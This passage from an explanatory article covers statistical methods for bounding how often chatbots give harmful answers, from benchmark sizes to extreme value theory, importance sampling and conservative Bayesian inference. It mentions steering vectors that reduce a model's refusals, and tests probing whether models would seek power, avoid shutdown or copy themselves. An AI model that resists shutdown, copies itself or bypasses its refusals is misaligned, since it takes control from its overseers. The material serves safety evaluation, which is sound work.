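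The preprint has a single author and claims no new mathematics, and most of it is easy to check. The sample sizes in the table are correct, though Kaur's first version gave 298 and 457 instead of 299 and 458, each one answer too few. The comparisons between suites are less reliable because they depend on assumed harm rates.

The abstract's claim that a clean result can outweigh a single failure is misleading. Kaur writes that with 520 prompts and a rate of 1%, the clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence. But a model that fails 1% of the time should fail about five times in 520 prompts, so a single failure is also evidence for the lower rate. It shifts the odds towards safety by a factor of about seven, compared with fourteen for a clean result. Since both results favour safety, the comparison doesn't show that a clean result could cancel out a failure.

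Kaur also reviewed nine published reports on frontier models and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both failures and trials. Kaur calls this review preliminary. If its finding is right, readers can't compute even the simplest bound for most published safety results.

### Harms frequent enough to measure

Kaur mainly defends benchmarks against critics who consider them close to worthless, and the defence is convincing for frequent harms. Kaur's example of a frequent harm has a rate of 8%, which gives it a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 36 prompts. In AdvBench's 520 prompts it would occur about 42 times, and the evaluator could then bound the rate at about 10%, close to the true rate. Half of the eight suites are also large enough to compare two models reliably at the 8% rate.

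Many errors that matter to users are at least this frequent. Bedi and colleagues cite studies of AI-written medical text in which up to 42% of summaries contained at least one unsupported statement. In their own data, GPT-5 labelled between 4.4% and 8.5% of summary sentences as unsupported. A set of 350 would include many examples of errors this common, and the relevant quantile isn't extreme.

Their results, none of which required bounding a one-in-a-thousand event, support the case for small sets. On new documents, the average share of summaries with an unsupported sentence that the tool failed to flag ranged from 5.7% to 12.8% across collections, below the 15% target. In a trial with clinicians covering 75 reviews, the tool and the clinician together caught 79% of omissions, compared with 50% for clinicians working alone, with no increase in review time.

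However, the strength of this argument depends on the target. With a 15% target, about one summary in seven may still contain an unsupported sentence that nobody has flagged. Bedi and colleagues call this target moderate and suggest a lower one where missed content is more harmful, as in medication plans for patients leaving hospital. Their method needs at least 19 documents to certify 15% with 95% confidence, and at least 299 to certify 1%. Their smallest calibration set has 86 consultations, so even a flawless result on it could not certify a target below 3.4%.

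## Going beyond the limit by assuming or sampling more

With 1,000 graded answers, the evaluator cannot bound any quantile beyond 0.997. The proof of this limit uses an erratic chatbot whose terrible answers are so rare that a random sample can easily miss them. To get past the limit, the evaluator can assume that the tail has a regular shape, measure more than one score per question, sample in a way that finds terrible answers more often, or use evidence from before the test. Each option replaces the distribution-free guarantee with one that depends on more conditions.

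### Fitting a curve to the largest losses

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. Take the losses above a high threshold u and subtract u from each. For most familiar distributions, as u rises, these excesses come to follow a single family of curves, the *generalized Pareto distribution* (GPD). Under a GPD, the share of excesses larger than y is

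(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ sets the typical size of an excess, and the shape ξ sets how quickly large excesses become rare. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy and very large losses keep occurring, and if ξ is zero, the tail is exponential. If ξ is negative, losses cannot exceed u + σ/|ξ|. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026) compares this result to the central limit theorem, which makes the normal curve a good approximation for averages of many kinds of data.

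The evaluator picks a threshold, fits σ and ξ to the losses above it and extends the curve. If the threshold is the β₀ quantile, the estimate of a higher quantile is

Q(β) = u + (σ/ξ) × (((1 − β₀)/(1 − β))^ξ − 1)

With 1,000 losses and a threshold at the 0.95 quantile, only 50 losses determine the curve, but the formula gives a value for any higher quantile, including the 0.9999 quantile. Engelke and colleagues call the number of losses above the threshold the effective sample size. Lowering the threshold gives more losses to fit and makes the fit less noisy, but the GPD may describe them badly.

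In their view, extrapolation is hard because flexible models assume almost nothing and so can behave arbitrarily where there are no data. Any guarantee there requires an added assumption, and extreme value theory supplies a mild one. They mention AI weather models, which handle record-breaking weather less well than physical models do.

The assumption is mild because it concerns only the limit as u rises, so it gives weak protection at a fixed n. Suppose the scores of the erratic chatbot's terrible answers, 0.11% of the total, are spread evenly between 0.99 and 1 instead of all being 1. The tail above 0.99 is then exactly a GPD with ξ = −1, which satisfies the assumption. But a GPD fitted to a sample that missed these answers would still describe only the ordinary scores. The evaluator therefore has to assume that the tail already has its limiting shape at the threshold, and 1,000 answers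 cannot confirm this. If graders score in steps, even the limiting condition fails, because the top score has a positive probability.

### A small error in the shape, tenfold beyond the data

The next table shows how sensitive the extrapolation is. Suppose the loss is the cost of a mistake in dollars, with no maximum. The evaluator has 1,000 losses, the threshold is $100 at the 0.95 quantile, and σ is $100. On average, one loss in a sample of this size exceeds the 0.999 quantile, and the 0.9999 quantile is exceeded a tenth as often.

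| Fitted shape ξ | 0.999 quantile | 0.9999 quantile | CVaR at β = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $491 | $721 | $821 |
| 0.2 | $693 | $1,333 | $1,766 |
| 0.4 | $1,045 | $2,853 | $4,855 |

If the true shape ξ is 0.2, an estimate of 0 makes the 0.9999 quantile 46% too low, and an estimate of 0.4 makes it more than twice its true value. Errors of this size are common. The standard error of a maximum-likelihood estimate of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√k for k losses above the threshold, which is 0.17 for 50 losses. Reducing it to 0.05 would take almost 600 losses above the threshold, or about 11,500 examples in total.

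The table slightly overstates the problem because it keeps σ fixed. In a real fit, an overestimate of ξ usually comes with an underestimate of σ, and the two errors partly cancel. With this correlation included, the standard error is about $170 for the 0.999 quantile and $640 for the 0.9999 quantile, or 25% and 48% of the estimates.

An error in the shape ξ affects CVaR more than it affects the quantile. Under a GPD, the average excess over a higher quantile Q is (σ + ξ(Q − u))/(1 − ξ), so the error enters through Q and again through the denominator. If ξ is 1 or more, CVaR is infinite.

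### Extreme conformal prediction

Pasche and colleagues use the GPD in conformal prediction, where ordinary calibration gives an infinite bound once the tail fraction drops below 1/(n + 1). When they used the GPD's quantile estimate directly as the bound, it often covered too few cases with small calibration sets, because the fit is noisy and the GPD is only an approximation. Their method instead uses the upper end of a confidence interval for a slightly higher quantile. Their rule guarantees marginal coverage of at least that quantile's level times the interval's confidence level.

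The rule is exact, but it needs an interval that actually has its stated confidence. The usual intervals for GPD quantiles reach that confidence only as n grows and under further conditions on the tail. Pasche and colleagues acknowledge that their method therefore lacks the finite-sample guarantee of ordinary conformal prediction, and call this unavoidable.

They tested it on simulated data with 1,000, about 3,200 and 10,000 calibration examples and tail fractions from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000, repeating each setting 100 times. The noise was either normal or heavy-tailed, and the threshold was always the 0.95 quantile. The most cautious of their three intervals, computed from the profile likelihood, reached the target coverage on average in every setting when the prediction model was perfect. With a realistic neural network, it fell slightly short only in the most extreme setting, a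 tail fraction of one in 100,000 with 10,000 examples. For normal noise, all three intervals were wider than necessary.

With 1,000 examples and a tail fraction of one in 100,000, the method has to calculate a 99.9995% confidence limit for the 0.999995 quantile from only 50 losses. The calculation failed numerically in as many as 85% of repetitions with 1,000 examples, at most 2% with 3,200, and none with 10,000. When it fails, Pasche and colleagues recommend using a bootstrap interval, which resamples the data.

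Pasche and colleagues also forecast the daily flow of the river Aare in Bern one day ahead, with ten years of calibration data and 38 years of test data. Ordinary conformal prediction gave infinite ceilings at the 0.9999 level. The new method gave finite ceilings, and the flow exceeded them no more often than the target allowed, whichever prediction model was used. This is weak evidence at that level, because even a perfect ceiling would be exceeded only 1.4 times on average in 38 years. A ceiling with twice the target exceedance rate would still have about a 23% chance of being exceeded at most once, treating the days as independent. They also left out all the data after 1999 because of a major shift in the river's behaviour. A ceiling that should be exceeded once in 27 years relies on the distribution staying the same for about that long, and AI systems and their traffic change much faster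 than rivers.

### How close each question came to failing

A graded answer shows only whether the chatbot failed on one attempt. Its answers vary between attempts, so each question has its own probability of drawing a harmful answer, which Jones and colleagues call its *elicitation probability*. Even if the chatbot passes on all 1,000 questions, their elicitation probabilities differ, and the largest show how the risk grows towards the tail before any failure appears.

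Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and assume that the highest scores have an exponential tail, the ξ = 0 case of the GPD. The logarithm of the share of questions above a given score then falls along a straight line. They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to find the score that one question in N should exceed. (Their printed formula for this step has the wrong sign on the intercept.)

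In terms of probabilities, each tenfold increase in the number of questions multiplies −ln p by the same factor. Suppose one question in 100 has a probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. The logarithm has shrunk by a third, from six powers of ten to four. Two more such steps give 0.2% for the top question in 10,000 and 1.7% for the top question in 100,000. If the second measurement had been one in 32,000 instead, the forecast for 100,000 questions would drop to 0.3%. A threefold difference in the last measurement therefore becomes an almost sixfold difference in the forecast after two steps.

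In the main experiment, a model wrote 100,000 questions on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 of these questions to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. For most of this work, the target was one specific harmful sentence, because a single pass through the model gives the exact probability of a given text.

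Across all settings, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. The average error was a factor of about 50, or 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, so the other 28% must have been wrong by more than three powers of ten on average. The average error fell from a factor of about 105 with 100 questions to about 22 with 1,000. A simpler method that fits a normal curve to all the scores did worse, with an average error of 2.4 on the same scale. Its forecasts were also too low, which is the more dangerous direction for a safety forecast, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail fit.

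The tail fit was more accurate when estimating the share of questions whose elicitation probability exceeds a set level. With 1,000 questions, its average error was a factor of about six, compared with about 11,000 for the normal curve. In a more realistic test, the researchers counted any answer containing a key piece of information as a failure and estimated each question's probability of failure from 100 or more sampled answers. Their forecasts of whether the worst question would fail more than half the time were right in 75% of cases.

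Another experiment varied the system prompt on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability had an average error of 0.05. Forecasts matter most when no prompt led the model to make the bad choice during evaluation, and in those cases the average error was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the normal curve.

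These forecasts come without confidence statements, and Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates among the improvements still to make. The largest of 1,000 elicitation probabilities is a distribution-free bound on the 0.997 quantile of that probability, while a forecast for 100,000 questions concerns a tail 300 times smaller. Between those two quantiles, the method relies on extrapolating the straight line. If one question in 50,000 contains an unusual phrase that always makes the model comply, the ten highest scores among 1,000 ordinary questions will not reveal it. Jones and colleagues also warn that the forecasts are sensitive to which questions are in the evaluation set, and that they did not study attackers who adapt or users whose questions change. Their largest test extrapolated by a factor of 1,000, but a service with a billion queries a day would need to extrapolate from 1,000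 questions by a factor of about a million.

### Rare outputs and rare prompts

Two chatbots can have the same failure rate of one in 10,000 for different reasons. The first gives a harmful answer to any prompt once in 10,000 attempts. The second always gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 10,000 and never to the rest. If an evaluator tests each chatbot on 100 prompts and collects 10,000 answers per prompt, the first should fail about 100 times, but there is a 99% chance that the second will not fail at all.

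Sampling many outputs per prompt can therefore measure rare outputs, but it cannot find rare prompts. The difference also matters for methods that change how items are sampled, because they need each item's probability under normal sampling. The model provides this probability for outputs, but nobody has it for prompts from real users.

### Drawing harmful answers on purpose

*Importance sampling* draws outputs from a version of the model that produces harmful ones more often, then corrects for the change. Let p(x) be the probability that the original model gives output x to a certain prompt, and let q(x) be the probability that the altered model gives it. The weight of the output is w(x) = p(x)/q(x). The evaluator draws k outputs from the altered model, and the estimate of the harmful rate r is

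(sum of the weights of the harmful outputs drawn) / k

The estimate is correct on average. An output appears in the sample with probability q(x) and contributes p(x)/q(x), so its expected contribution is p(x). Adding this up over all harmful outputs gives r. The altered model must be able to produce every harmful output that the original model can, since the estimate would otherwise miss some of them.

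For the variance, the average of the squared contribution is the sum of q(x)w(x)², which equals the sum of p(x)w(x), over harmful outputs. This is r times w̄, the average weight of a harmful output from the original model. The variance of the estimate is therefore

r(w̄ − r)/k

In direct sampling, every weight equals 1, so the variance is r(1 − r)/k. For small r, importance sampling needs about w̄ times as many samples as direct sampling for the same precision.

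Suppose r is one in 10,000 and the altered model makes every harmful output 1,000 times as likely. Then w̄ is 0.001, about 100 of 1,000 samples are harmful, and the standard error is about 10% of r. Direct sampling with 1,000 outputs has a standard error of about three times r.

The method can go wrong without visible sign. Suppose a tenth of the original model's harmful outputs are of a kind that the altered model produces ten times less often. Each of these has a weight of 10, which raises w̄ to about 1 and removes the whole gain. But a run of 1,000 samples has only a 0.1% chance of drawing one, so nearly every run gives an estimate 10% too low with a small apparent error. If 90% of the harmful outputs were of this kind, nearly every estimate would be ten times too low.

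### What a valid bound needs

A finite-sample bound requires a known upper limit W on the weight of any harmful output. The altered model then produces harmful outputs at a rate of at least r/W, because each one has q(x) = p(x)/w(x), which is at least p(x)/W. After k clean samples from the altered model, the rule of three bounds its harmful rate by about 3/k, so at 95% confidence

r ≤ 3W/k

If harmful outputs appear, each sample contributes a number between 0 and W, so any valid bound on the average of a bounded loss applies.

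If W is 0.001, 300 clean samples from the altered model bound r at one in 100,000, compared with one in 100 for 300 ordinary answers. But W is 0.001 only if every possible harmful output is at least 1,000 times as likely under the altered model as under the original, and an evaluator can rarely prove that.

The evaluator can prove a limit on W by mixing the two models, for example by tossing a coin before each output and using the original model on heads and the altered one on tails. Every output is then at least half as likely as under the original model, so W is 2. A clean run of 1,000 samples bounds r at 0.6%, twice the 0.3% from direct sampling. The estimate may be far more precise than with direct sampling, but the guaranteed bound is worse.

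The evaluator can apply the same reasoning to prompts from a log of real traffic. Suppose a classifier marks 2% of the logged prompts as risky, and the evaluator grades 500 answers to risky prompts and 500 to the others. Each group's weight is its share of traffic divided by its share of the sample, which is 0.04 for risky prompts and 1.96 for the rest. If all 1,000 answers are clean, the bound on the overall failure rate is 0.59%, compared with 0.30% for 1,000 clean answers to random prompts. If the evaluator could prove that only risky prompts can cause failures, the 500 clean answers to them would give a bound of 0.012%.

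### Savings in recent experiments

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* creates the altered model by adding a vector to the original model's internal activations, which makes the model less likely to refuse. The researchers gave 313 harmful requests to five open models. When each model gave its single most likely answer, between 0.3% and 16.6% of the requests drew a harmful answer. When each model gave 10,000 random answers per request, between 17.9% and 99.5% of the requests drew at least one.

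Importance sampling with 1,000 outputs per request, and sometimes 500, roughly matched direct estimates from 10,000, which the paper summarises as 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The comparison leaves out requests for which direct sampling found no harm, so it cannot check the lowest estimated rates, some of which are below one in a billion. Leaving out these requests also biases the comparison toward those whose harm rate direct sampling overestimated by chance. A request with a true rate of one in 100,000 produces harm in only a tenth of runs of 10,000 outputs, and in those runs the direct estimate is at least ten times too high.

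The estimates also depend heavily on how a prompt is worded. Another model reworded 309 of the requests in 25 ways each without changing the meaning, and the estimated probability of harm often moved by several powers of ten, in one case from about 5 in a trillion to 0.15%. A precise estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to the next. The researchers used estimates for 30% of the reworded requests to predict the highest risk among the other 70%. The predictions were close, but both groups were rewordings of the same requests. The method also needs the model's weights, and the automatic judge's errors affect every estimate.

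Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model rather than an altered one. They start many answers and pause them at intervals. They then generate several continuations of the partial answers that look likely to turn harmful and drop others at random. Each answer has a weight that keeps the total probability right, so the estimate is correct on average however the partial answers are grouped, though bad grouping increases its variance.

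In one experiment, a small model's story turned toxic about 1.24 times in 100,000. Each method used 14,336 samples per run, and Liu and colleagues report results over 40 runs. They define the gain as how many times more samples direct sampling would need for the same variance. They give no gain for the two methods that use an altered distribution, so the table's gains for those methods come from applying the same definition to the reported spread.

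| Method | Average estimate (per 100,000) | Standard deviation between runs | Gain over direct sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted ensemble, best grouping | 1.29 | 2.00 | 2.2 |
| Weighted ensemble, grouped by toxicity score only | 1.86 | 4.79 | 0.38 |
| Weighted ensemble, random groups | 2.14 | 7.00 | 0.18 |
| Steered model, as in *Estimating Tail Risks* | 1.67 | 3.72 | 0.63 |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 | 4.31 | 0.47 |

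The best grouping saves only about half the samples. Every standard deviation in the table is larger than the true rate, so a single run of any of these methods is unreliable. On this prompt, the two methods with an altered distribution had more variance than direct sampling, whereas the other paper reported 10- to 20-fold savings. The comparison uses a single prompt and comes from the developers of a competing method, but it shows that the savings depend heavily on the case.

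Liu and colleagues also changed the definition of harm after sampling, as an evaluator might when moving to a lower loss threshold. A broader definition raised the true rate from 4.4 to 28.9 in 100,000. Estimates that reused the samples from the altered distributions were about 60% too low, because those samples had concentrated on the original kind of failure. The weighted ensemble, whose samples all come from the original model, gave estimates within 2% of the true rate with its better groupings.

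In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) estimate the probability that a random input makes a small model choose a particular next word or word fragment, where that probability is between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Their reference values come from more than four billion random inputs. An event with a probability of one in a billion should occur only about four times among them, so the rarest reference values are rough.

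Methods that search over texts with importance sampling often found no input that triggered the target, so they estimated its probability as zero. An older method, which recombines parts of the model's internal activations as if they were independent, avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest targets. Parulekar and Liu's method estimates the probability of a one-in-a-billion event by breaking it into a chain of more common events, each conditional on the last, and multiplying their probabilities. It was less biased than the older method but more erratic from one target to the next, and it relies on a fitted distribution for the activations.

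When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, the new method did as well as the older one or better. When underestimates were penalized much more, the older method did better because it is biased upward. Standard error measures break down when an estimate is zero, so Parulekar and Liu propose one that stays finite. A zero estimate from any of these methods doesn't support an upper bound unless the weights are bounded.

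The largest reported reduction in model calls comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues, who study "five nines" reliability, or one failure in 100,000. They calculate that estimating such a rate with a standard error of one in a million takes about 10 million model calls. They generated many school mathematics problems by changing the numbers in templates, and found that a few values caused most of the failures. In one template, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite made about 82% of its errors on particular values. Sampling failure-prone values more often took up to 156 times fewer calls than uniform sampling.

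Failures outside the oversampled region limit the possible saving. If 18% of failures are spread over ordinary inputs, their weights stay close to 1 or higher, so w̄ can't fall much below 0.18 and the saving is at most about 5.6-fold. A 156-fold saving from a simple two-way split would require more than 99% of failures to lie in the oversampled region. The experiment also had an advantage over real traffic, because the researchers generated the problems themselves and so knew the exact probability of each one.

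### Evidence from before the test

An evaluator may have reasons to trust a system before grading any answers, such as the record of an earlier version or a careful engineering process. Reliability researchers developed *conservative Bayesian inference* for evaluators who cannot justify a full prior, and have applied it to road tests of self-driving cars. The evaluator states only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most one in 10,000. The method then uses the least favourable prior that fits this belief.

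For a clean test, the least favourable prior is easy to find. Suppose the evaluator has confidence θ that the failure rate is at most a, and wants to show that it is at most b, a higher rate. To make the clean result as unconvincing as possible, the prior puts all of θ at exactly a, where a good system is least likely to pass, and all the rest just above b, where a bad system is most likely to pass. After n clean answers, the odds that the rate is at most b are at least

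(θ / (1 − θ)) × ((1 − a) / (1 − b))^n

The second factor is the same kind of likelihood ratio that Kaur uses for benchmarks. The next table shows how many clean answers it takes to become 95% sure that the failure rate is at most 0.1%, starting from a belief that it is at most 0.01%. The distribution-free test, which uses no prior belief, needs 2,995 clean answers.

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 0.01% | Clean answers needed |
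|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

The saving comes entirely from the prior belief. The evaluator is already 90% sure before the test, and the 830 answers raise this to 95%. If the evaluator starts only 50% sure, the conservative calculation requires more answers than the ordinary test. The 95% is a degree of belief, so it doesn't limit how often a bad system passes. A chatbot with a failure rate of 0.11% would pass, with no failures in 830 answers, about 40% of the time.

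Self-driving cars show why the saving is attractive. Human drivers in the United States have roughly one fatal accident per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three, a car must drive about 300 million miles without a fatal accident to show that it is at least as safe. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is ten times as safe as a human driver needs about 83 million, by the earlier formula. That is still a lot of driving, and a software update during the test may mean that the earlier miles no longer count.

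After a single failure, the guarantee vanishes, because the least favourable prior can place all of θ on a failure rate of zero, which the failure has ruled out. To prevent this, the evaluator must also assume that the rate is no lower than some floor. With a floor of one in 100,000 and 90% prior confidence, reaching 95% confidence takes about 5,400 answers with one failure. The ordinary test that allows one failure needs about 4,740, so the prior no longer reduces the number of answers needed.

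The method doesn't check the beliefs it starts from. Engineers assessing a car's braking software may have proofs, inspections and years of records from similar components to support a figure like 90%. An evaluator making the same claim about a chatbot needs evidence about its rare failures from a source other than the 1,000 graded answers. The previous version's failure rate is good evidence only if the new version fails in the same way.
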